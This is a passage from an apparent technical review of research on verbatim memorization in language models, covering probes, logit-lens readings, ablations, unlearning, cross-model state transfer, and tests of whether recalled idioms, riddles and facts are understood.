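|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.347 | 0.537 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.191 | 0.449 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.297 | 0.471 |

A signal seems to carry over from one memorized text to another, including in Mistral 7B, which Li and colleagues also tested. When the classifier was trained on randomly shuffled labels, its accuracy was close to 50%, as expected.

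One control weakens the result considerably. Rupa and Andy ran the same test on an untrained version of Pythia 70M with random weights, which could not have memorized anything. The average was still 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model on the same seven texts, so more than half of the supposed signal was present without any training. Licences and website notices share many words, and even random weights preserve some information about which words a text contains.

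In the model with random weights, the signal was strongest in the first layer (0.327) and had vanished by the last. In the trained model, it peaked at 0.643 in the fourth of six layers. The signal in the later layers is therefore better evidence of something learned than the signal in the first layer. A further test used 30 sequences that the researchers had confirmed were in the Pile, with paraphrases generated by a fixed procedure. The signal in that test reached 0.413 in the best layer.

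When Rupa and Andy removed the direction the classifier found from the fourth layer of Pythia 70M, the signal there fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model continued to recite the text. The typical probability of each memorized token fell by at most 11%. The direction was therefore not what made the model recite, which shows that a classifier can detect memorized text without finding the process that reproduces it.

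Rupa and Andy selected most of their memorized texts by average token probability, so their groups also differ somewhat from those an exact-match test would produce, and the classifier may be detecting text that is easy for the model to predict.

For factual questions, the classifier may instead be detecting correct answers. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a linear classifier trained to do this. For each question, the researchers give a model one correct and one incorrect answer, take the hidden state at the last token of each, and train the classifier to tell which is which. They use the classifier to measure how much knowledge the model has retained, regardless of what it says in its own answers.

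In an exact-match test on PopQA or CelebrityParent, the memorized group contains only prompts the model answered correctly, and the non-memorized group contains only prompts whose answers were scored as incorrect. A classifier trained on those labels could get the same score by detecting correctness, confidence or recall. To tell these apart, a researcher could test it on control text that the model completes correctly. If the classifier assigns those completions to the memorized group, it has learned to recognise correct or confident answers. If it assigns them to the non-memorized group and still recognises memorized texts it was not trained on, there is much stronger evidence that it detects recall.

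## How each group's answer is produced inside the model

The hidden state at the last layer already contains a finished prediction, so researchers look at earlier layers to find out whether a model computes recalled answers differently from other answers. Some read off what the model would predict at each layer. Others change something inside the model and check whether it still gives the same answer.

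### Reading a prediction at every layer

Each layer of a transformer adds something to the hidden state it receives and passes on the result. Hidden states from all layers therefore have the same length, and any of them can go through the step that normally follows only the last. This technique is the logit lens. For the hidden state hℓ at layer ℓ, it computes

pℓ = softmax(E hℓ)

where E is the same output matrix as before. The result is a provisional prediction, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers usually follow one token through the layers and note its rank and its probability. For "crying over spilt" in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, the readings for "milk" might look like this (the numbers are invented):

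| Layer | Rank of "milk" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | Almost 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.70 |

"Milk" can rank first with a probability of only 0.05 because the rest is spread over some 50,000 other tokens.

The logit lens assumes that the middle layers encode tokens the same way as the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this assumption often fails. The logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including GPT-Neo, and even where it seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, uses a separately trained correction for each layer.

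Probabilities are also more sensitive than ranks to the length of the hidden state. If a hidden state doubles in length without changing direction, every score doubles. The ranks stay the same, but a token that was 2.7 times as probable as another becomes 7.4 times as probable. A late rise in probability can therefore come partly from longer vectors, unless the researcher first evens out their length by applying the model's final normalisation step. The formula that Haviv and colleagues give omits this step.

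### Two phases in GPT-2 and BERT

Haviv and colleagues applied the logit lens to memorized idioms, non-memorized idioms, and Wikipedia snippets of similar length. In each case they tracked the token the model finally predicted, which is a wrong word for a non-memorized idiom.

For memorized idioms, the averages show two phases. In the first, called candidate promotion, the answer climbs to the top of the ranking while its probability stays near zero. In GPT-2 large, the climb lasts until about layer 20 of 36, where the probability is still below 0.1. In the second phase, called confidence boosting, the probability rises steeply and ends above 0.6 on average in all four models. The other two sets show no clear phases, and their final probability is around 0.2.

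The answers to memorized idioms also start lower in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. In GPT-2 medium, their average rank at the first layer is about 6,000, compared with 3,000 for non-memorized predictions. Word rarity probably explains little of this difference, because Haviv and colleagues found that a token's first-layer rank correlates only weakly with its frequency in Wikipedia (−0.22 for GPT-2 medium). They suggest that early layers pick up local patterns such as common word pairs, which are enough for many ordinary predictions, whereas an idiom's last word depends on the whole prompt.

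The type of word may also matter. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that early layers rank frequent tokens highest as rough guesses, and that models predict function words in earlier layers than content words. "Milk", "molehill" and "ear" are content words, whereas a model that misses an idiom may well continue with a function word such as "the". Some of the difference in starting rank could therefore come from the type of word predicted, regardless of whether the model recalled it.

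The first phase is also less typical than the averages suggest. Haviv and colleagues sorted GPT-2 medium's memorized idioms into seven clusters, and the largest, with 55% of the idioms, started near the top rank and so had little room to rise. If those idioms started close to rank 1, the other 45% must have started at an average rank of around 13,000 to bring the overall average to 6,000. The second phase was more consistent, since every cluster showed the steep rise and ended with a probability above 0.5.

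Even so, the gap between 0.6 and 0.2 could arise without recall, for the same reason as with LLaMA-2's idioms. A calibrated model with GPT-2 medium's match rate would show a gap of 0.4 if its top probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.31. That much spread is plausible for a mix of easy and hard prompts.

The curve for facts was similar until the last two layers. For the LAMA-UHN statements that GPT-2 medium completed correctly, the answer reached a top rank at around layer 16 and its probability then rose to 0.62, but it fell to 0.21 in the last two layers. Haviv and colleagues attribute the drop to the other correct continuations of such statements. So even on their account, a memorized answer need not have a high final probability.

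They also trained a classifier that used these readings to tell the two groups of idioms apart. Since they balanced the test sets, guessing would score 50%.

| Information given to the classifier | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at every layer | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 77.6% |
| Rank at every layer | 63.2% | 59.5% | 73.3% | 64.5% |
| Probability at the last layer only | 79.5% | 83.3% | 77.7% | 74.2% |
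| Last hidden state | 72.0% | 72.5% | 72.7% | 66.0% |

The classifier does well with probabilities from every layer, but it can reach most of that accuracy from the output alone. The earlier layers add between 0.7 and 6.5 percentage points. The classifier does much worse with ranks, which are supposed to show the first phase. The groups therefore differ mainly in how confident the final prediction is.

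### Switching off parts of a layer

A reading of hidden states can't show which layers the answer depends on. Haviv and colleagues therefore took 100 idioms that GPT-2 medium had completed and disabled parts of its feed-forward blocks. They treat the output of such a block as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

In the sum of terms mⱼvⱼ, each weight mⱼ depends on how well the hidden state matches a learned pattern, and each vector vⱼ makes certain tokens more probable. The researchers set some of the weights to zero in up to three consecutive layers at a time. One version removed the ten terms that contributed most to the sum, and the other removed all the others.

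Removing the smaller terms from the first layer changed the prediction for all 100 idioms. The effect shrank quickly over the first ten layers and slowly after that. Removing them in layers 2 to 4 lowered the correct word's rank by about 60 places. In the upper layers, the correct word nearly always stayed first, although its probability could fall by up to a third. Haviv and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the idiom in the early layers and that the later layers mainly add confidence.

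That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands because the experiment disabled the early layers only for memorized idioms, with no comparison group. Every later layer works on what the early layers produce, so disabling the early layers would probably disrupt predictions for any text. Tying them to memory would require showing that disabling them changes memorized predictions more often than equally confident predictions on text the model has not memorized.

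### The late jump in newer models

Chen and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing comparison, at least for the logit lens. They applied the lens, with the final normalisation, to sequences where a model had matched either all 32 target tokens or none.

In both groups, token probability rose gradually in the early layers and jumped in the later ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the late jump is mostly a general part of producing output. Memorized tokens still had much higher probabilities than non-memorized ones and became highly predictable well before the last layer.

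Confidence boosting therefore doesn't distinguish recall, since the steep rise also occurs in text the model gets entirely wrong. Higher probability is still a mark of memorized tokens, although it also accompanies correct guesses. Candidate promotion remains untested because Chen and colleagues tracked probabilities and did not report ranks. The two studies also average over different sets of predictions. An idiom gives one prediction, right after the prompt, while a 32-token sequence gives 32, most of which come after several correct target tokens.

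Chen and colleagues propose a two-stage account in which early layers prepare the memorized content and later layers turn it into output. They base it partly on their noise experiment, in which memorized sequences recovered less well than unmemorized ones from noise added after the first layer. In the feed-forward blocks, the noise disturbed memorized sequences less at first and more in later layers. They interpret this as a strong early signal that needs precise processing later.

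The effect of the noise depends heavily on the model. Code and other structural text made up 51% of the sequences that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 1 still completed at the lowest noise level and 91% at the highest, so most of the prose had dropped out. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the share barely changed (44.4% and 44.6%). If memorized text had a sensitive, specialised pathway, that pathway would have to be much more robust in some models than in others.

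Chen and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that most affect memorized completions. A head is one of several units in a layer that each compute their own attention weights. The researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer, then measured how many tokens of a memorized sequence changed. Replacing a head in the first layer changed about 15% of the tokens on average in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 1 and about 5% in the 7-billion-parameter version.

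For each kind of text, they then listed the most important fifth of the heads. They compared each pair of lists by dividing the number of heads in both by the number in either. Two random lists would score about 11%.

- **Sequences of the same kind** scored between 58% and 97%, depending on the model.
- **Different kinds of text** scored between 14% and 52%, and the overlap was usually smaller in larger models.
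- **Heads on every list** made up 1.4% of all heads in OLMo 3 32B, but there were none in Pythia 12B or the two larger StarCoder models.

Chen and colleagues replaced heads only while the model was reciting memorized sequences. The heads on every list matter for code, legal text and prose alike, but they may simply be ones the model needs for writing anything. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far in taking them as a sign that some heads are crucial for memorization itself, for the same reason as with the idioms. The results do show that reciting code and reciting prose rely on partly different heads, and that models from the same family have similar profiles. In the two models whose shared heads they mapped by layer, most of those heads were in the early-middle layers. Pythia 12B had steadily fewer after that, while OLMo 2 13B had some in the middle-to-late layers too.

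### Gradients and rare words

Stoehr and colleagues used a different measure on GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model. They compared their fully matched passages with those that had at most ten matching tokens. For each weight, they computed the gradient of the negative log-likelihood, which indicates how much a tiny change in that weight would alter the model's prediction of the passage. They recorded the largest gradient in each component of each layer, averaged over 50 passages from each group.

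Gradients were larger overall for the non-memorized passages, as expected for text the model predicts badly. They were also concentrated more in the higher layers for these passages than for the memorized ones, whose gradients lay more in the lower layers.

A large gradient shows that a weight influences the prediction, but the weight may influence many other predictions too. Stoehr and colleagues therefore looked for weights that affect memorized passages and leave the rest alone. They used a training objective with two parts:

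−NLL(memorized passage) + KL(other passages, new model against old)

Minimising the first part of the objective makes the memorized passage less probable. The second part, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises any change in the model's predictions for non-memorized passages. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) had the largest gradient under this objective. This matrix determines what information the head passes on from the tokens it attends to.

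Next, they trained the model on this objective for ten steps, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed more of the memorized text and damaged other passages less than training all the weights did. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not work. The experiment is stronger evidence than the gradients alone because it shows that changing these weights changes recitation.

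However, it doesn't show that the text was stored there. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) repeated the procedure and then tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage. Some moved the split between prompt and target, and others replaced words with similar ones. Under this method and a related one, the model still produced 22% of the supposedly removed passages in full with the original prompts, and 56% with the best altered prompt for each passage. The training had stopped certain prompts from producing the text but left much of the text in the model.

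Head 2's behaviour is clearer than what it stores. Stoehr and colleagues measured how much attention each head in its layer gave to each prompt token just before the model generated its first token. Head 2 attended more to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between a token's frequency rank and the attention it received. In one newsletter notice, it attended to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads attended more to punctuation and common words. Replacing "email", which was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, with a random token reduced the number of matching tokens by 45.

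They suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. This is a reasonable guess, since rare words identify a passage better than common ones. But they measured the correlation between the head's attention and word rarity over all their passages, including the non-memorized ones, so the head appears to attend to rare words whether or not the model has memorized the passage.

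### Which tokens depend on the prompt

If a prompt works as a key to a stored passage, every token of the passage should depend on the prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this in models where they could isolate the effect of training on a passage. They made two copies of a partly trained Pythia model and continued training both on nearly identical data. The treatment model's data included passages published after the Pile's cutoff, repeated at a fixed rate, while the control model's data did not.

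To test one token of a memorized passage, the researchers ran the treatment model on the prompt and the passage up to that token. They then replaced the hidden state of one prompt token at one layer with a hidden state from a random text. If the prediction changed, it depended on that state. Repeating this for every prompt token and layer showed whether the prediction depended on the prompt at all.

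The first token after the prompt always depended on the prompt, but the share of tokens that did so fell further into the passage. Many of the later tokens depended on nearby text in ways that resemble grammar. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening one, and an object depended on its verb. In passages without such structure, the tokens depended more on relatively rare words in the prompt, as Stoehr and colleagues also found. A check on 50 memorized sequences from the Pile in Pythia 6.9B gave similar results.

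The completions depended on the prompt mostly through the middle layers, where hidden states represent more than individual words. This may explain why a prompt can still work after its wording changes. Pythia 6.9B continued the opening of the first Harry Potter novel correctly when the Dursleys became "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one". It failed when they became the Kingsleys with the address unchanged, or when "proud to say" became "glad to say". Changes that preserve the general meaning are more likely to work than random ones, but they can still fail.

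The control model, which had not memorized the passages, also predicted about 25% of 2,000 tokens in them correctly. Huang and colleagues infer that a quarter of the tokens come from ordinary language modelling. The result shows only that a quarter could have, since the treatment model may have recalled some easy tokens anyway. The share would probably be higher for normal text and larger models, because these models had 160 million parameters and some of the passages had their tokens shuffled, which makes them harder to predict from grammar.

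For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues asked whether the treatment model had learned new processing or mainly reused what both models had. They transferred hidden states from the treatment model to the control model while it read the same prompt. For each attention or feed-forward block, they compared three rates at which the control model then produced the next memorized token:

- p(none), when the block works on the control model's own input
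- p(in), when the block receives the treatment model's input but uses the control model's weights
- p(out), when the treatment model's output replaces the block's output.

The share of the block's effect that the control model's weights can reproduce is

R = (p(in) − p(none)) / (p(out) − p(none))

If the three rates were 10%, 40% and 60%, R would be 30/50, or 60%. In most blocks, R was above 50%, so weights that had never been trained on the passage accounted for more than half of the effect. R was lowest, at around 30%, in the feed-forward blocks of layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks of layers 1 and 4. Those blocks differ most between the two models and are the most likely to hold information about the passage. No single transfer carried the whole passage. The control model could produce one or two memorized tokens this way, but almost never four in a row.

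In another test, Huang and colleagues separated attention from the feed-forward blocks by training a model with its attention weights frozen. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, this model still memorized about 40 tokens on average, roughly 80% of what a fully trainable model memorized. When the passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples, the model with frozen attention could not memorize it. Feed-forward blocks can therefore store most of a frequently repeated passage, with general-purpose attention retrieving it.

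### Bypassing attention

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, altered attention in trained GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion. For each family, they collected 15,000 passages, nearly all of which the models completed with an exact match. The targets were 50 tokens long for GPT-Neo and 32 for Pythia. They then made every token in one layer attend only to itself, so the layer still processed each token but could no longer bring in information from earlier ones.

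Bypassing attention in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers removed many exact matches and barely affected scores on standard benchmarks. Bypassing it in the early layers removed almost all exact matches, but the model also fell to chance level on the benchmarks and wrote incoherent text. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorization, and attention in the earlier layers for general ability.

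They support this with a bound on how far the bypass can move the output of a layer:

‖change‖ ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − α) + error

Here α is the weight that the last token normally gives itself, M is the largest distance between its vector and that of any earlier token, and W is a linear approximation of the feed-forward block. The error term covers what the approximation misses. If a token already attends mostly to itself, α is near 1 and the bypass changes little. A change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, each of which can enlarge it. The bound limits the size of the change but doesn't give its actual size. The reasoning applies to any intervention, and it gives a simple explanation for why switching off early feed-forward blocks did so much damage in GPT-2.

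The late-layer results also have a weakness, because an exact match is much easier to destroy than a benchmark score. If the bypass left the model with a 95% chance of getting each token of a memorized passage right, the model would complete only 19% of 32-token targets (0.95³²) and 8% of 50-token targets (0.95⁵⁰). The same small disturbance would often leave its preferred answer to a multiple-choice question unchanged. Menta and colleagues also counted matching tokens, but in freely generated text, where one early mistake can change everything after it.

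The benchmark results are consistent with this. The bypass lowered scores less on PIQA and ARC-Easy, which ask multiple-choice questions about everyday physics and school science, than on HellaSwag and LAMBADA, which test how a text continues. LAMBADA is closest to the recitation test because it asks for the last word of a long passage. Late attention may therefore help a model carry exact wording forward in general, including wording it has memorized.

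The effect was also weaker in larger models. When Menta and colleagues bypassed a quarter of the layers at once, exact matches dropped to nearly zero in every model, whichever quarter they chose. Bypassing the last quarter differed only in that it harmed the model's other abilities the least.

### Early or late layers

Dentan and colleagues draw attention to the apparent conflict between the studies that point to early layers and the one by Menta and colleagues. Their own classifiers associated guessed text with the lower layers and recalled text with the top ones. The studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the answer:

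| Study | Model | Target | Intervention or measure | Layers that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haviv and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | 1 token | Switching off feed-forward terms | First 10 of 24 |
| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | 50 tokens | Gradients | Lower, with one head in layer 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 1 to 4 tokens at a time | Swapping states between two models | Layers 1, 3 and 4 of 12 |
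| Menta and colleagues | GPT-Neo and Pythia, 1.3B to 12B | 32 or 50 tokens | Bypassing attention | Last quarter |

Much of the conflict disappears once the conclusions are stated more narrowly. Menta and colleagues also found that early layers are necessary for recitation, but set them aside because the model needs them for everything else as well. Haviv and colleagues found late layers dispensable only for ranking a single word first. When they damaged the upper layers, the right word still ranked first, although its probability fell. That makes no difference to a match over one token, but over 50 tokens, a reduced lead means another word will sooner or later rank first.

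The type of component also matters. Haviv and colleagues disabled feed-forward blocks, while Menta and colleagues bypassed attention. Early feed-forward weights could store information about a passage while the model still needs late attention to track its position in the text. The frozen-attention result shows that this division is possible, although it comes from a small model and passages repeated far more often than most.

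The best evidence about storage comes from Huang and colleagues, because only they compared models that did and did not train on the same passage. Their evidence moderately favours the lower layers, but even there the control model's weights reproduced about 30% of the effect. There is good evidence that attention in late layers helps models produce long exact copies, but little evidence that those layers store the copies. A direct test would apply both kinds of intervention to every layer of one model, with short and long targets, and compare memorized passages with unseen text that the model predicts equally confidently. This test could not easily include the logit lens if the model were GPT-Neo.

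### One label for a mixture of tokens

The measurements inside the models mostly change gradually with the number of matching tokens, even though the exact-match label divides passages into two groups. Stoehr and colleagues also computed gradients for passages with 11 to 29 and with 30 to 49 matching tokens, and the pattern shifted smoothly across the range, with no jump at 50. A passage whose first mismatch is at the last token is therefore much more like the memorized group than like a passage with a mismatch at the first token.

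In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) found that the matching tokens in Pythia models' half-matched sequences mostly come first, followed by a run of mismatches. The entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely it spreads probability across possible next tokens, is low during the matching part and rises once the output departs from the target. The last layer's hidden states also vary with the number of matching tokens, and they are close together for sequences with similar numbers.

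Counts of whole passages make the division look sharper. In the 2026 comparison, most sequences had few matching tokens, with a separate spike at a full match. Generation probably produces some of this gap, because a single early mistake can give a low score to a passage the model has memorized almost perfectly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which also studies Pythia, measures how often the correct next token ranks first and questions whether a strict 32-token match is a robust definition of verbatim memorization.

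Mixed dependence causes a different problem, because a passage can be correctly labeled as memorized even when some of its tokens involve no recall. Suppose a model recalls the unusual words of a 50-token passage and predicts the rest from grammar. The passage goes into the memorized group, but an average over its tokens mixes recall with grammatical prediction. If a quarter of the tokens involve no recall and have the same measurements in both groups, the average difference between the groups is only three-quarters of the difference on recalled tokens.

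Where the model fails in a passage also matters. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the smallest sets of components that could start or continue a recitation. Components that could start a recitation could also continue it, but some could only continue it. So a model may fail to begin a passage that it could have continued.

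One-word targets avoid the mixture within a passage because the model has only one word or token to predict. But they test only the start of a recitation, where the output depends most on the prompt. Results from idioms may therefore not apply to the later tokens of a long passage, which the model often predicts from the text just before them.

For long passages, researchers can label each token separately. Chen, Han and Miyao trained a small transformer to predict from Pythia's hidden states and related statistics whether each generated token would match the target. It was right for about 80% of tokens, compared with just over half for always choosing the more common label. It got every token right in at most 11% of 16-token targets. These labels record only whether tokens match, so a word the model predicts from grammar counts the same as one it recalls. Telling the two apart requires something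 like Huang and colleagues' control model, which shows which tokens a model can predict without having seen the passage.

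## Whether a model that recalls a text also understands it

A model that has memorized a text may or may not understand it. For example, a model that completes "every cloud has a silver" with "lining" may be able to explain the proverb, may know only the words, or may know a stock meaning that misleads it when someone is describing an actual cloud. An exact match doesn't distinguish between these cases, so researchers have to make the model do something else with the text, such as choose its meaning, answer an altered version or give the same fact in a different order.

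### Idioms a model can complete and explain

Kim and colleagues compared memorized and non-memorized idioms from their collection of 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish, each with its figurative meaning. After filtering the idioms, they sorted them by whether a model could supply the last word, then tested the same model on their meanings.

The rule for sorting idioms into the memorized group depended on the model. The researchers used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 through APIs, where outputs can vary even at a temperature of 0, the setting closest to greedy decoding. They therefore ran each prompt five times and put the idiom in the memorized group if at least one output began with the target's first token. For Aya-Expanse-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, they could read the probabilities directly and required only that the target's first token be among the five most probable.

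The five-run and top-five rules are both looser than an exact match under greedy decoding. If a model produced the right word in one run out of five on average, and the runs were independent, the five-run rule would still label the idiom memorized 67% of the time, because one correct run is enough. Under the top-five rule, a model that continues "play it by" with "the" can count as having memorized "play it by ear" if "ear" is among its top five predictions. Using different rules for different models also makes their scores hard to compare. Aya-Expanse memorized 80% of its English idioms and GPT-4o 67%. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models may not memorize more idioms, but Aya-Expanse was probably tested under the looser rule.

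To test understanding, they asked what each idiom means and offered five options. Two of the wrong options resembled the idiom's literal wording and two resembled its true meaning. Each question appeared three times with the right answer in a different position, and the model had to choose correctly every time, which random guessing would achieve less than 1% of the time. The table gives the accuracy in four of the languages for equally large groups, with the memorized group first:

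| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 86.9% / 73.6% | 76.3% / 61.7% | 60.1% / 46.6% | 60.6% / 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% / 77.6% | 92.1% / 87.8% | 62.2% / 51.2% | 54.4% / 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.7% / 91.0% | 96.9% / 93.1% | 67.1% / 54.3% | 73.9% / 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% / 90.4% | 93.4% / 80.0% | 83.3% / 72.9% | 85.9% / 72.4% |

Every model did better on the memorized group in all six languages, by 4 to 16 percentage points. The label therefore predicts understanding, but only weakly for any one idiom. GPT-4o's two English groups had 731 idioms each. It chose the right meaning for 705 of the memorized idioms and 661 of the others, so almost half of the idioms it understood were ones it had failed to complete. Its errors were less evenly divided, with 26 in the memorized group and 70 in the other.

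The memorized group's advantage may come from the frequency of its idioms rather than from recall of their wording. Kim and colleagues did not match the groups for frequency, and a common idiom gives a model more chances to learn both its last word and its meaning. A model could also choose the right option because it had memorized the definition, since the English meanings come from Wiktionary, which is very likely in the models' training data.

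In *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?*, Liu, Koto and colleagues (2023) used a test that is harder to pass from a memorized definition, because the model has to apply the definition to a new situation. They put 2,313 proverbs from six languages into short conversations and asked what the speaker meant, offering one right and one wrong answer. They measured memorization by last-word completion too, and concluded that memorizing a proverb did not mean understanding it in conversation. Their models were older, and guessing between two options scores 50%, so a modest advantage would have been harder to detect. The two studies would also be consistent if the label predicts knowledge of a definition better than the ability to use it.

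Models can also use context to infer a meaning they haven't learned. When Kim and colleagues added a sentence that used the idiom, Qwen2.5's accuracy in Turkish rose from 37% to 69% and GPT-4o's from 71% to 91%. In English, where there was less room to improve, GPT-4o's rose from 92% to 95%. These figures combine idioms the model completed with idioms it failed to complete, so they don't show whether context helps most with the second group.

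Reasoning had a less consistent effect. Asking Qwen2.5 to think step by step lowered its accuracy in four languages and raised it in Korean and Turkish, its two weakest. QwQ-32B, a version of the model trained to reason, did best in all six languages when it reasoned before answering.

Models also did better on idioms whose meaning they rated as easy to infer from the words. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason from the parts of an idiom. However, the models were given each idiom's meaning when they rated it, and a model may rate the meaning as easier to infer if it has already learned the idiom.

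### When the familiar answer is wrong

A model that strongly associates a phrase with its usual figurative meaning can misread the phrase when it is literal, as when someone drops a tin and spills the beans. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested both uses in 18 languages and dialects. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right meaning for 98.6% of figurative uses and only 40.2% of literal ones. The nine models averaged 76% on figurative uses and 43% on literal ones.

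Without any context, Gemini strongly preferred the figurative meaning. Mixtral had almost no preference and scored highest on literal uses across all the languages, at 64% compared with Gemini's 51%. Some of the literal errors may come from the test, because the annotators wrote the answer options for dialogues and reused them for separate sentences. Even so, native speakers of nine of the languages averaged 94% on a sample of the questions, compared with 81% for the best proprietary model in each language.

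The study also looked for a direction between memorization and reasoning inside Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers averaged the hidden states for prompts that called for reasoning and subtracted the average for prompts that called for memory. Adding a tenth of this difference to the model's hidden states, to push the model towards reasoning, raised accuracy by 0.36 percentage points. Subtracting the same amount, to push it towards memory, raised accuracy by 0.44 points.

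Almheiri and colleagues conclude that memorization and reasoning are "not cleanly separable". Their experiment is too weak to support even this conclusion, because they tried 15 layers for each language and task and reported the best one. With that many attempts, a push in a random direction would probably also produce a small gain.

Riddles give clearer evidence that recall can mislead. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and altered each so that the trick no longer applied. One original riddle offers three doors, which lead to a fire, an assassin and a lion that has not eaten for three years. The lion's door is safest because the lion must be dead. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion has gone only three days without food. The first door is now safest, but a model that answers from memory would still choose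 the lion's door.

Nine models answered every riddle ten times. They were right 84.9% of the time on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while 100 people who took the same test scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model treated the riddle as if it needed a trick when it didn't.

To measure recall, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They scored the continuation with ROUGE-L, which is a graded measure rather than an exact match. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were 1.43 times as high on the original riddle and 0.76 times as high on its altered version. Starting from the average accuracies, that would be a rise from about 85% to 89% on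 the original and a fall from about 51% to 44% on the altered version.

The calculation allows for some models being better, and some riddles easier, than others. It therefore supports the view that part of the success on the originals came from recall instead of reasoning. It is still a correlation, and the recall test covers the wording of the riddle, not its answer. The models also differ a great deal in how far familiarity misleads them:

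| Model | Riddles continued almost word for word | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of riddles, but Gemini answered the altered versions correctly more than twice as often. A model can evidently recall a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. All nine models answered without extended reasoning, so the study doesn't show how well they would do with it.

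### Learning a fact without its wording

With real texts, it is hard to tell whether a model learned a fact from one document or from thousands. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They had GPT-4o make up events, write a fact sheet for each, and turn the sheets into news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events, and the researchers kept only those it could not answer without seeing the documents.

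Besides verbatim memorization, they distinguish factual memorization, in which a model restates a text's content in different words, and stylistic memorization, in which it reproduces a text's style but not its content.

They then trained Llama and Gemma base models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. Before training, the models completed almost none of the documents' last 50 tokens, and they never learned to complete documents held out of training. The held-out documents serve as a control, so an exact match on a training document very likely reflects memorization.

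Training on the documents also improved the models' answers to multiple-choice questions that were not in the training data. The improvement began well before the strongest models could reproduce all the document endings, so the models didn't need to memorize the exact wording to benefit from the content.

The models memorized the fact sheets fastest but improved least on the questions, even though the sheets list the facts plainly. One likely reason is that the documents express each fact in several ways. The comparison is confounded, though, because there were only 100 fact sheets, about two-thirds of them used for training, so the models trained on each sheet far more often than on each document.

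Learned facts also don't explain all of the gains on the questions, because accuracy rose almost as much for events left out of training. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's fiction tends to contain, or the invented events may overlap more than intended. A researcher who tested only the events in the training data would have credited the whole improvement to learned facts.

A model can also memorize facts by rote and later learn to use them. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had models memorize pairs of subjects and objects joined by a meaningless token. They then fine-tuned the models on a small set of prompts that expressed the relation in ordinary language. Across eight models, this fine-tuning let the models use the memorized pairs through meaningful prompts. A test between the two stages would have shown recall without understanding.

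Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that a model can't learn a language as well as possible without memorizing some of its training text. They illustrate their measure of memorization with two people who learn a German paragraph by heart, only one of whom speaks German. Both can recite it, but the German speaker could have predicted much of it and so relies less on memory.

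Their measure compares a model's loss on a text with the lowest loss it reaches when trained without that text:

memorization = (lowest loss without the text − loss with the text) / lowest loss without the text

If a model trained on the text has a loss of 0.2 on it, and the lowest loss for a model trained without it is 0.5, the score is 0.6. This measure resembles the causal definition by Lesci and colleagues, but its baseline is stricter because it uses the lowest loss that the model trained without the text reaches at any point in training.

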